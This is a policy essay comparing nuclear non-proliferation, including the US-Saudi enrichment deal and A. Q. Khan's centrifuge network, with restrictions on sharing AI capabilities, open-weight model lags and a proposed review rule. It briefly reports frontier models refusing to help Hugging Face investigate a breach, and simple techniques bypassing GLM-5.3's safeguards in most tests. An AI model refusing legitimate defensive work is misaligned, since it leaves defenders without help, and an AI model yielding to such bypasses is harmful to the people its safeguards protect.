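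The broad reading fits the text better, since the treaty bans weapons but not enrichment. Even the Arms Control Association (2026), which opposes helping Saudi Arabia to enrich, accepts that the country can legally do so under IAEA safeguards. But being free to enrich does not entitle a country to receive centrifuges from others. The words "fullest possible" leave suppliers discretion over what to sell, which the Nuclear Suppliers Group uses to restrict enrichment exports.

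A country can also temporarily lose the freedom to enrich uranium. In 2005 the IAEA's Board found that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement, and from 2006 the UN Security Council ordered it to stop enriching. Iran cited Article IV and kept enriching. The 2015 nuclear agreement let it enrich to a low level but did not settle the legal dispute. Iran later enriched uranium almost to weapons grade while denying that it wanted a bomb. In The Economist's *Arms race would start a nuclear chain reaction*, the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, deplores this as nuclear bluffing.

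### Agreements that bar enrichment, and one that may not

American companies can sell reactors only to countries that have a nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States, known as a 123 agreement after a section of US law. In its 2009 agreement, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) gave up enrichment and reprocessing, and it now runs four power reactors on imported fuel. American politicians call these terms the "gold standard", but few countries have accepted them. Menton (2026), in *Is the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Moving From the Gold Standard*, counts 26 agreements in force, of which only those with the UAE and Taiwan meet that standard. The UAE also secured the right to revise its agreement if a neighbour gets better terms from the United States.

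That neighbour may be Saudi Arabia. After more than a decade of talks, the American and Saudi energy ministers signed a 30-year agreement in July 2026. It sets out a possible route to enrichment:

- The two governments first carry out a two-year joint study of whether enrichment makes sense.
- If they then agree in writing, a plant in Saudi Arabia could enrich uranium to 5 percent.
- After a further study they could raise the limit to 20 percent, by which point the plant would have done most of the work of reaching weapons grade.

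Press reports describe a "black box" plant that Americans would build and run, keeping Saudi staff away from the centrifuges. *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal* (Davenport, 2026) cites a report that if the study recommends against enrichment, Saudi Arabia could still pursue it after ten years, alone or with another partner. Two confidential letters may contain the details.

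The agreement does not require Saudi Arabia to adopt the Additional Protocol, which lets IAEA inspectors look for undeclared activities. A substitute arrangement would let inspectors visit at short notice, but only at sites where the two countries cooperate. It would probably not cover a plant that Saudi Arabia later built without American help.

Congress received the agreement in August. On 15 October, two Democratic senators introduced a resolution to block it (Senator Jeff Merkley's office, *Merkley, Markey Announce Joint Resolution of Disapproval on U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal*, 2026). On 1 December, they expected a vote within days (Zengerle, *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact*, 2026). Opponents would need enough votes in both houses to overcome a presidential veto, and AGSI expected the agreement to take effect later that month (*Congress and the U.S.-Saudi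 Nuclear Deal*, 2026). President Trump has added the condition that Saudi Arabia must first join the Abraham Accords, and so recognise Israel, but this condition is not in the agreement's text.

Supporters argue that if the United States refuses, Russia or China will sell Saudi Arabia what it wants with fewer conditions. That is plausible for reactors but doubtful for enrichment. Neither country has shown much interest in transferring enrichment technology, and Russia's state nuclear company prefers to sell fuel for a reactor's whole life. The think tank FDD (2026) worries that the American offer could lead Russia and China to abandon their restraint.

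Saudi Arabia rejected the gold standard through years of negotiation, so insisting on it might have produced no agreement and no extra inspection. Brookings' *A way forward on a US-Saudi civil nuclear agreement*, written while the Biden administration was negotiating, argued that insisting on it would be a loss for non-proliferation. Dropping the Additional Protocol is harder to defend, since more than 140 countries have accepted it.

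Each exception also encourages other countries to ask for one. In November 2025 Trump dropped America's long-standing opposition to enrichment in South Korea, and the UAE may now have grounds to reopen its own agreement.

### Why guaranteed fuel did not end the demand

Most countries find it cheaper to buy enriched uranium than to make it. If their normal supply fails, eligible IAEA members can buy fuel material from a reserve in Kazakhstan that the agency has stocked since 2019. If governments wanted enrichment only to fuel power plants, these sources would satisfy nearly all of them.

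Some countries fear that suppliers will cut off their fuel for political reasons and that no fuel reserve would cover the loss. In the 1970s the Shah's government lent France about a billion dollars and took an indirect 10 percent share in Eurodif, a French enrichment plant. Iran never received enriched uranium from the plant after the 1979 revolution. Iranian officials have cited the episode ever since as a reason to enrich at home.

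Other countries want the industry and the status it brings. In 2023 the Saudi energy minister announced plans for the "entire nuclear fuel cycle", including fuel for export. The commercial case is weak. The IAEA and the Nuclear Energy Agency jointly reported that some Saudi uranium deposits were "severely uneconomic" to mine, and the American energy secretary, Chris Wright, said of the Saudis, "They don't even have a nuclear reactor yet." But governments often pay extra for an industry they consider modern, and some resent a rule that lets other countries enrich uranium but not them.

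A government may also want to be able to build a bomb later. Saudi Arabia's crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, said in 2018 that if Iran developed a nuclear bomb, "we will follow suit as soon as possible". The Atlantic Council's *With a Saudi deal, the US begins ‘Plan C’ for nonproliferation* predicts that many of the countries Iran attacked in 2026 will conclude that they would benefit from their own deterrent. CFR's *The Saudi Nuclear Deal Would Set a Dangerous New Proliferation Precedent* warns that the United States may be supporting a Saudi strategy of hedging, which means staying close to a weapon without building one.

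A fuel guarantee addresses only a country's fear that its supply will be cut off. A supplier can test for that fear by offering a large stockpile and several sources of fuel. If the government still insists on its own fuel plant, it wants something else, which could as easily be prestige as a bomb.

### The demand for sovereign AI

Governments now talk about "sovereign AI", meaning AI that a country can build or run under its own control. No treaty gives them a right to it, and they have not promised anything in return, as NPT members did. A country that trains its own frontier model therefore breaks no agreement.

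The two leading AI powers offer different answers. In Shanghai in July 2026, China's president, Xi Jinping, called for "a just and equitable system for global AI governance" and presented the new World AI Cooperation Organization as a response to the Global South. China's premier, Li Qiang, has argued for distributing computing power and know-how more widely. At the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, the White House's technology chief, Michael Kratsios, rejected multilateral governance in favour of bilateral deals. Both accounts come from Ahmad (2026), *From Atoms for Peace to AI for Allies*, an essay in a Pakistani newspaper about whether poorer countries will own AI or merely rent it.

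The main American offer is a programme to export complete AI systems, which Trump set up by executive order in July 2025. Groups of companies put together packages of chips, data centres, models, security and applications, and the government helps to sell them abroad. A buyer can have the machines on its own soil and call the result sovereign, but it will still need American chips to replace the first ones as they age, and American permission to buy them.

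Pablo Chavez, writing for the legal website Lawfare, uses the term "sovereignty gap" for the difference between the independence that countries want and the dependence they are being sold. Ahmad uses the phrase too, and compares what these countries are being sold with Atoms for Peace, under which, in his view, the United States shared its expertise but kept the right to withdraw it. Pakistan learned this when the United States imposed sanctions over its nuclear programme. Those sanctions were a response to a real weapons programme, so they are a poor guide to how the United States would treat a hospital.

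The June 2026 order that cut off access to Anthropic's newest models is much better evidence for Ahmad's argument, because it affected foreign users whom nobody had accused of anything. He argues that it showed a Pakistani university, an Indian hospital or a Nigerian finance company that the knowledge they had built into their work had only ever been licensed to them.

### Three different wishes

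"Sovereign AI" can refer to wishes that carry very different risks.

| Wish | What it takes | What the supplier gives up | Reasonable answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control over data | Storage at home, and limits on what the provider can read | Some ability to spot misuse | Yes, with access to records after a serious alert |
| Running models locally | Chips and downloadable weights | Any control over how people use that model | Yes, if the model is already public or passes tests under retraining |
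| Training frontier models | Tens of millions of chip-hours and an experienced team | Control over who can create new dangerous capabilities | Usually no, but perhaps a share in a joint project |

Before it argues about rights, an agency should ask which of these a government wants. A health ministry worried about patient records needs the first, and perhaps the second. A country that wants a model fluent in its languages can adapt an open one, or train a small one with a computing grant. It can reasonably call either model sovereign, and neither brings the country close to the frontier.

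A country's demand for its own capability is easier to meet in AI than in uranium enrichment. A country that wants a national AI project for prestige can choose from many harmless ones, but no enrichment plant is harmless, because even a small one gives its owner much of what it needs to make a weapon.

### The recipients' case

Governments that want more than this still have a strong case. A health minister cannot sensibly make hospitals depend on a service that a foreign official can end in an afternoon, especially when foreign users have no one to appeal to, as was the case in June.

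Suppliers also make exceptions for friendly countries. India never joined the NPT, yet the Nuclear Suppliers Group gave it an exemption in 2008. De Guzman (2026) reported in *U.S. Reaches Landmark Nuclear Deal With Saudi Arabia* that the United States was still pressing Iran to give up its enriched uranium in the same month that it signed an agreement opening a route to enrichment for Saudi Arabia. There were reasons for each decision, but a government studying the record could conclude that it would gain more from being useful to the supplier than from restraint.

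The restraint is also one-sided. The NPT obliges the nuclear powers to negotiate towards disarmament, though they have done little about it, while the leading AI powers have promised nothing similar. The American government's AI Action Plan aims for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance", and other countries have little reason to support that goal by holding back.

A country that gives up AI development may lose far more than one that gives up enrichment. Electricity made with imported fuel is as good as any other, but with imported AI, foreign companies decide which languages the model handles well, which questions it refuses and how much it costs, and most of the profits go abroad. If AI comes to do a large share of the world's work, a country without its own would have to keep paying foreign companies for much of the work in its economy.

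These arguments justify a dependable supply, equal rules and a good deal of local skill. They are less persuasive as a case for every country to train frontier models. Each new developer is another place from which dangerous weights can leak, and people in other countries bear part of that risk. Training its own models would not make a country independent either, because nearly every country would have to import the chips. Belfield estimates that the largest training run possible by 2030 would require cumulative investment of hundreds of billions of dollars, more than almost any company could afford, let alone a poor country.

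### Bargains offered in return for restraint

Several researchers have proposed giving countries something in exchange for accepting limits. In "Chips for Peace" (2024), the legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe suggests that the United States and its allies commit to regulating their own frontier AI, sharing the benefits of safe systems widely, and using their control over the chip supply to stop outsiders from undercutting them. This partly answers the complaint that restraint is one-sided, because these countries would bind themselves first. But they would still decide what counts as safe and how much to share.

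Belfield's version of an NPT for AI, the Secure Chips Agreement, uses access to advanced chips as the reward for compliance. An international agency would certify each country's regulation of frontier AI, and countries without a certificate could not import advanced chips. For a country with no frontier developers, compliance might require little more than a law and occasional inspections of its data centres, and in return it would get a reliable supply of chips. But chips are needed for almost everything, so refusing them to a country would hurt its hospitals and universities as well as any reckless developer. The threat would also be weaker if another supplier offered good enough chips without conditions.

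In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) propose a Frontier AI Collaborative, a partnership of governments and companies that would develop or acquire advanced AI and spread access to it. They compare it with the IAEA's fuel bank and with the international authority that the Acheson-Lilienthal committee wanted to put in charge of dangerous nuclear plants. They suggest, more speculatively, that access could persuade countries to join a system of rules. They acknowledge that the partnership might be unable to distribute its systems widely because they are dual-use, and that many societies would struggle to use them.

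All three proposals rely on the leaders continuing to share after the others have given up their alternatives. Stafford and Trager examine when a leader would have reason to keep sharing.

### A model of sharing for restraint

Their working paper describes a contest between two countries, a leader and a laggard, over many periods. In each period a country can pay for research, which sometimes produces a discovery and sometimes an accident that harms both countries. The first country to accumulate enough discoveries reaches "transformative AI", a breakthrough that benefits the winner and hurts the loser from then on. Nobody knows in advance how many discoveries it will take. In every period, even after the breakthrough, the countries split the benefit of any discovery they both have, and a country keeps the whole benefit of any discovery only it has.

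Under the deal, the lagging country stops its research. Each time the leader discovers something new, it shares one older discovery with the other country, so the gap between them stays the same. If either country breaks the deal, the race resumes permanently.

In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, a discovery is worth 0.9 per period to a sole owner, or 0.45 to each country if both have it. Research costs 1, and each country that does research causes expected accident losses of 0.25 to both. Suppose the leader has five discoveries and the laggard has three of the same ones. The leader then earns (3 × 0.45) + (2 × 0.9) = 3.15 per period from its discoveries, and the laggard earns 3 × 0.45 = 1.35. Their payoffs for one period are:

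| | Both race | Bargain |
|---|---|---|
| Leader | 3.15 − 1 − 0.5 = 1.65 | 3.15 − 1 − 0.25 = 1.90 |
| Laggard | 1.35 − 1 − 0.5 = −0.15 | 1.35 − 0.25 = 1.10 |

Both countries do better under the bargain in that period. But they also care about the breakthrough, after which the winner gains 1 and the loser loses 4 in every later period. With these numbers, the bargain holds only if the gap is exactly two discoveries. If the gap is one, the laggard has too good a chance of winning to give up. The leader shares because it fears losing, and that fear fades as the gap grows. If the gap is three or more, the leader prefers to stop sharing, because a discovery it keeps to itself is worth an extra 0.45 in every later period, while the laggard's accidents reduce its payoff by 0.25, and only until the contest ends.

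In this example, even a country that is far behind keeps doing research. It has a 40 percent chance of a discovery each period, and the countries value each period's payoff 5 percent less than the one before. Ignoring any chance of winning, a period of research is worth 0.4 × 0.45 × 19 ≈ 3.4 to it, more than the cost of 1.25.

Lower stakes do not necessarily help. When Stafford and Trager cut the loser's penalty from 4 to 1, the leader would not share whatever the gap between it and the laggard, because it had too little to fear from losing. But if discoveries bring only small everyday benefits, a laggard that is far enough behind will stay out of the race.

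They also tested paying the laggard instead of sharing technology with it. Payment works in some cases where sharing does not. In others, the laggard refuses the money because it foresees falling so far behind that the leader no longer needs to pay. Sharing avoids this problem by keeping the laggard close enough to resume the race.

In the model, the laggard can enforce the bargain only because what it receives also brings it closer to the breakthrough. This is a problem for anyone trying to share AI's benefits without its dangerous capability. Hosted access is safer to give, but a country that accepts it and stops its own research will presumably fall behind, as it would if it took cash, and lose its means of holding the supplier to the deal. The safer the benefit is to share, the more the recipient needs some other protection, such as a contract, a stockpile or an agency that the supplier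 does not control.

For some parameter values, the bargain in the model still holds when one side cannot see what the other is doing. But the model leaves out a lot, including that there are many countries, that companies do most of the research, and that nobody has a unit for measuring discoveries. Its numbers therefore should not guide estimates of how far behind a real country ought to be.

The superpowers made concessions in the NPT partly because several countries were close to building a bomb, and Article IV then covered every member, including those that posed no threat. Countries with little bargaining power today may likewise do best by negotiating alongside those that could plausibly build strong AI models of their own.

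### What each remedy concedes

An agency can reduce a recipient's dependence in several ways without helping it to train a frontier model.

| Remedy | What the recipient gains | What the supplier concedes | What remains unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several suppliers | No single company can end the service | Some business and influence | Governments can act together, and most suppliers need American chips |
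| Notice before a cut-off | Time to switch | Speed in ordinary disputes | Emergencies, and finding a replacement |
| Local copies of older models | A service that nobody can switch off | All control over those weights | The models fall behind, and the recipient has to maintain them |
| Joint ownership of a facility | A vote, a share of the income and trained staff | Sole control over who gets access | The host country can still seize or block it |

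Local copies of a model offer a country the most security for the least risk, provided the model would be safe to publish. Nuclear fuel suppliers can offer nothing quite as good, because a stockpile of fuel runs out. An agency could hold copies of older models that companies have not published, and release them to a country if its supplier cuts it off without an agreed reason. The agency should accept only models that would pass its tests for sharing weights, because it may have to hand them over.

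Joint ownership appeals to governments that want standing and industry as well as supply, but it doesn't guarantee supply. Iran's share in Eurodif brought it no fuel. Shared projects can also leak technology. In the 1970s A. Q. Khan, an engineer at a Dutch company working on centrifuges for the European enrichment firm Urenco, took designs home to Pakistan. The Arms Control Association warns that a black-box plant in Saudi Arabia could leak information through the joint study or the Saudi regulator, and that the Saudi government might seize the plant after a quarrel.

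A shared AI centre would face the same problems, and a thief could copy its models' weights far faster than they could learn to build a centrifuge. A better arrangement would put the centre in a country that none of the main users fears, let members run models there without copying them, and require a vote of several governments to suspend a member. The supplier's government would also have to promise not to override that vote, the concession it will least want to make.

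None of these remedies will satisfy a government that wants a weapon, and an agency should not keep improving its offer to win it over. For other governments, the agency could copy the clause that the UAE obtained in 2009 and let any recipient reopen its agreement if another gets better terms. Recipients would have less reason to fear that the supplier's friends were getting a better deal. The agency would also have to think harder before making an exception, because it could expect every other recipient to ask for the same one.

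## Setting an expiry date on each restriction

Even if every recipient accepts an agency's terms, a restriction works only until people find another way to get what it withholds. The agency therefore has to estimate how long each restriction will last and decide what should be ready when it fails. The gas centrifuge provides seventy years of evidence on how long restrictions last and what happens when they fail.

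### How the centrifuge spread

By 1954, the United States was trying to keep centrifuges from other countries. Burr's *The United States and Gas Centrifuge Technology* describes an American diplomat's report that June that Brazil had secretly sent chemists to occupied West Germany to learn about the machines and wanted to buy some from a German firm. According to *Part 1* (2021), a history of the later leak, the United States insisted in the 1960s that the Netherlands and other countries classify the technology, partly because it feared a foreigner would get the designs.

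American officials had reason to doubt that secrecy would hold. The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* describes a study in which the contractor Union Carbide found that even a relatively poor country could secretly build a centrifuge plant for weapons. To build it quickly, the country would need help from others with more experience.

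A. Q. Khan, who took Urenco's designs home to Pakistan in the 1970s, later provided that help. He had built a network of foreign suppliers for Pakistan's own plant, then turned the network into a business. In 1987 he offered Iran the designs and a starter kit of parts for $3 million, according to The New World's *The father of Iran's nuclear programme*. The CIA knew of the sale by 1989, but its analysts thought it was a one-off or had produced no results. The IAEA later found that Khan had remained Iran's main nuclear supplier throughout the 1990s.

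North Korea and Libya were Khan's customers too. In October 2003 Western governments stopped a ship, the BBC China, carrying thousands of centrifuge parts to Libya. RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux?* recounts that a factory in Malaysia had made the parts. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) cautions that nobody outside the network knows everything Khan sold.

Secrecy had therefore held for perhaps fifteen years before one employee broke it, and the stolen designs then helped four countries.

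### Whether centrifuges are still hard to build

Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argues that nearly any state could now build a basic centrifuge without Khan's help. The design dates from the 1960s, and ordinary manufacturing tools have since improved so much that a country needs neither foreign assistance nor export-controlled materials. Kemp bases this on the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries and on once-secret American and British studies. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that fourteen countries succeeded with technical and human resources that many developing countries could now match.

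*Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025) quotes an estimate by Kemp that a plant able to enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year would fit in a school cafeteria and run on one diesel generator. Such a plant might have cost as little as $20 million in 2014.

Yet few states have built centrifuges, and fewer have built bombs. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, Kemp explains that most countries with centrifuges, including Italy and Sweden, seem satisfied knowing they could make a weapon. They value their economic and security ties with countries that oppose proliferation, and most governments see forgoing the bomb as part of behaving responsibly.

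That explains well why capable countries hold back, but it doesn't establish that all the others could succeed, since most have never tried. Khan's customers also paid for designs and parts that, if Kemp is right, they could have made themselves. Libya failed even with the network's help, which Kemp attributes to the country's political and bureaucratic institutions. These cases fit better with Union Carbide's finding that a country can build centrifuges alone but that help saves it years. Kroenig's statistics on countries that already had weapons programmes suggest the same.

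Refusing to export centrifuges is therefore still worthwhile, but it is no longer enough by itself. Governments used the years when few countries could enrich uranium to negotiate the NPT and build up IAEA inspection. The treaty and inspections now provide much of the protection that the scarcity of centrifuges once did.

### How far behind downloadable models are

Restrictions on AI models have much less time to work. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which scores old and new models on a common scale. For each downloadable model, Raschka measures the time from when a publicly available closed model first scored as high to when the downloadable model's weights were released.

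The best downloadable model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, came out on 4 November 2026 with a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, because it increases by a day every day until somebody publishes a better downloadable model. The lag at release is more useful for setting an expiry date. If an agency had withheld Fable 5.1's general level of ability from its first day, anyone could have downloaded the equivalent after 64 days. Amazon's Ergo, the best American downloadable model, was 175 days behind at release.

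Downloadable AI models seem to lag further behind closed models in cybersecurity than in general capability. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) used a cybersecurity version of the research group Epoch AI's capabilities index. The best downloadable model, Z.AI's GLM-5.3, matched the scores the leading closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found a shorter average lag on Epoch's general index.

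CAISI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, and the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) both tested the previous version, GLM-5.2, which came out in June. AISI describes its method in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. It gave models five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks and had them attack simulated networks. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

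| Source | Ability tested | Downloadable model | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 days by 3 December |
| Edwards and Emberson | General | The best from January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| AISI | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
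| AISI | Long attacks on simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Lee and Barry | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

CAISI found GLM-5.2 closer to the frontier in cybersecurity than overall, so hacking does not necessarily spread more slowly than other skills. Results vary partly because of timing. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for instance, came out after Lee and Barry published their result. Task length also matters, since a model may manage each step of an attack separately but fail to complete a sequence of 32.

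The choice of test questions may matter most. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lag by four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train their models towards questions they have seen, so the private benchmarks are probably a better guide.

It is also unclear whether the lag is shrinking. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months in cybersecurity for models released between January and September 2025, so the lag it measures has narrowed. But Epoch AI's average for general ability rose from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), which measures the length of the tasks models can complete, puts the lag at 4.4 months. It also found that task length was doubling every 3.9 months for downloadable models and every 5.5 months for closed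 ones. If both trends continued, downloadable models would catch up in less than a year.

All these figures understate the lag behind the best existing models. Raschka counts only closed models available to the public, and notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private. The longer lag gives defenders more time only if the developer tells them what its model can do before releasing it.

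### When a buyer could afford to train its own

The measured lags depend on companies such as Z.AI continuing to publish weights, and governments might restrict this. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August that the Trump administration seemed to be considering ways to regulate open models. If nobody published a comparable model, a buyer would have to wait until it could afford to train one.

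Suppose a capability costs *C* to reach today and the cost falls by a factor *k* each year. After *t* years it costs C/k^t. A buyer with budget *B* can afford it when C/k^t = B, so the wait is

t = ln(C/B) / ln(k)

If a model costs 300 million dollars to train and the buyer has 3 million, C/B is 100. At k = 3 the wait is 4.605/1.099 ≈ 4.2 years, and at k = 10 it is 2 years.

| Cost today, compared with the buyer's budget | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 10 |
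|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.1 years | 1.4 years | 1 year |
| 100 times | 4.2 years | 2.9 years | 2 years |
| 1,000 times | 6.3 years | 4.3 years | 3 years |

The result depends much more on *k* than on the budget. At *k* = 3, doubling the budget saves a buyer less than eight months.

*k* is hard to estimate. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. That makes *k* about 2.8, before allowing for cheaper chips. Their plausible range of 5 to 14 months gives values of *k* from 5.3 down to 1.8, so when C/B is 100, the wait is between 2.8 and 7.8 years. The estimate is also old, and it measures how well models predict text, which may not track the cost of a dangerous skill.

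Prices for running models are more recent but no easier to use. AISI compared pairs of models on tasks that both always solved, using the developers' advertised prices. Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, and GLM-5.2, released four months later, cost $6.12. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, and DeepSeek V4-Pro, released five months later, cost $0.28. The first pair implies a 2.5-fold fall and the second a 45-fold fall. The estimates differ partly because companies set their prices differently. An agency should therefore calculate the wait for several values of *k* and plan around the shorter waits.

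Falling costs also help the leaders. Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown, in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), separate two effects of more efficient training. More people can afford any given capability, and everyone gets more capability for the same money. At k = 3, the buyer with 3 million dollars can train a model next year that would cost 9 million today, while a developer that still spends 300 million can train one that would cost 900 million today. The leader may therefore stay just as far ahead even as all its earlier capabilities spread to others.

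### Using the delay to build defences

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the policy researcher Helen Toner distinguishes policies aimed at the frontier, wherever it is at the time, from policies aimed at a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice make smallpox. Export controls on chips can limit how many organisations can train the largest models of the day, but they can't stop somebody with eight chips in a basement from running a model that was at the frontier a few years ago.

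To permanently restrict a fixed AI capability, governments would have to monitor a growing number of people as the equipment required shrank. Toner compares this to a world in which nuclear bombs needed less and less uranium, until inspectors had to monitor anyone who owned enough soil. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* adds that even nuclear controls, which could rely on a physical bottleneck, took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation.

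Toner proposes treating the delay as an "adaptation buffer", a limited period in which governments know what criminals will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. In cybersecurity, governments could help power companies and hospitals strengthen their systems, and get the newest defensive tools into widely used software. In biology, they could screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and improve disease monitoring. Toner supports restrictions that lengthen the buffer, and testing that starts it earlier by giving advance warning. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) also presents adaptation as a complement to restricting what AI systems can do.

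Anthropic tried something like this with Claude Mythos Preview. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the selected organisations given early access found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Z.AI published GLM-5.3, which can also build complete attacks by itself. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past its protections 64 to 100 percent of the time. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, so they were assessing their employer's policy and a competitor's product, but the dates are not in dispute.

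Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued in late June that downloadable models had closed the gap and the restriction no longer mattered. That was a little early, because in AISI's tests GLM-5.2, the best downloadable model at the time, matched closed models from before Mythos Preview. Defenders still had about two months left.

A restriction can also hinder defenders. Axios reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts downloadable models, used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach after American frontier models refused to help. Making the delay useful therefore includes giving vetted defenders access to the restricted model.

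### Dangers with no defence ready

Adaptation buffers may be too short. Finding 10,000 vulnerabilities protects nobody until programmers fix them and users install the fixes. Browser makers often publish a fix in their code before they send users the update. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an experiment in which GLM-5.3 turned such fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for roughly 1,000 dollars each. Browser makers can respond by shipping updates faster, but a hospital with old equipment that is hard to update may need years.

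Biology is harder still, because although a government can stockpile masks within months, a vaccine that works against many related viruses may take many years to develop, if it is possible at all. If a defence takes three years to build and the capability spreads in six months, the public is exposed for two and a half years. Toner concedes that the strategy could fail if AI progresses rapidly or defences prove very hard to build.

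One sensible response is to start preparing earlier. Toner argued in early 2025 that it was already clear from tests that models would soon help novices create known pathogens, so the time to prepare had begun. The other response is to keep a restriction as long as it still slows anyone trying to do harm, even if it considerably hinders honest users. That is justified when the restriction blocks help with a pandemic weapon, where one success could kill millions, but it is much harder to justify for ordinary hacking, where the damage is usually smaller and defenders need the same tools.

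### A review rule

Each restriction should start with a written record of the capability it withholds, the harm it is meant to prevent, the defence being prepared in the meantime, and the date the restriction ends. That date should be when people are expected to be able to get the capability elsewhere or when the defence is expected to be ready, whichever is earlier. For a new hacking ability, the measured lags suggest an initial term of about six months.

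At each review the agency should measure four things:

1. **Availability.** Retrain the best downloadable model and test it for the withheld capability, as in the marginal-risk test. Use private questions and long tasks.
2. **Cost.** Estimate what a plausible misuser would pay by the cheapest route, including running a downloaded model, fine-tuning one or training one from scratch.
3. **Defence.** Count finished protection, such as the share of hospitals that have installed critical updates or the share of DNA orders that suppliers screen. Money spent and meetings held don't count.
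4. **Burden.** Record how many legitimate requests the restriction blocked, and whose.

Annual reviews would be far too slow for restrictions on AI models, since a downloadable model can catch up in 64 days. The agency should review these restrictions every three months, and also within two weeks of any downloadable model setting a new high score on the agency's tests. It could review chip controls yearly, because they aim at the frontier and new factories take years to build. Reviewing restrictions on enrichment technology every five years would probably be enough.

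| Evidence | Decision |
|---|---|
| A downloadable model has the capability after realistic retraining | Lift the restriction on that capability, and move the money and staff to defence |
| The planned defence works at the agreed level | Lift it, even if nobody else offers the capability |
| The capability is still hard to get and the defence is progressing | Extend for the time the defence still needs, up to six months |
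| The capability is still hard to get but the defence has stalled | Extend only for dangers that could kill on a very large scale, and replace the defence plan |
| A trial, theft or attack shows more danger than expected | Tighten at once for 30 days, then hold a full review |

Under this rule, the agency would have extended the restriction on Mythos Preview in July, when the best downloadable model still matched only older closed ones. The release of GLM-5.3's weights in August would have triggered another review. The agency could then have lifted the restriction on finding vulnerabilities but kept it on building attacks, where GLM-5.3 remained behind. Anthropic made a similar change to Fable's filters in September.

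If a review is late or the members disagree, the default should depend on whether the agency could reverse its decision. A limit on hosted access or computing credits should lapse on its end date unless the agency votes to renew it, because the agency can reimpose the limit later. Model weights and centrifuge designs can't be taken back once shared, so they should stay withheld until the agency votes to share them. To keep these restrictions from becoming permanent through neglect, the agency should have to publish its reasons each time an end date passes without a vote.

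Under the rule, enrichment technology would stay restricted for another five-year term, even though Kemp thinks nearly any state could build a centrifuge. A country working alone still needs years and may be caught in that time, whereas a supplied plant would save it most of the work. The case for renewal would weaken if states began building centrifuges without help within a year or two of deciding to.
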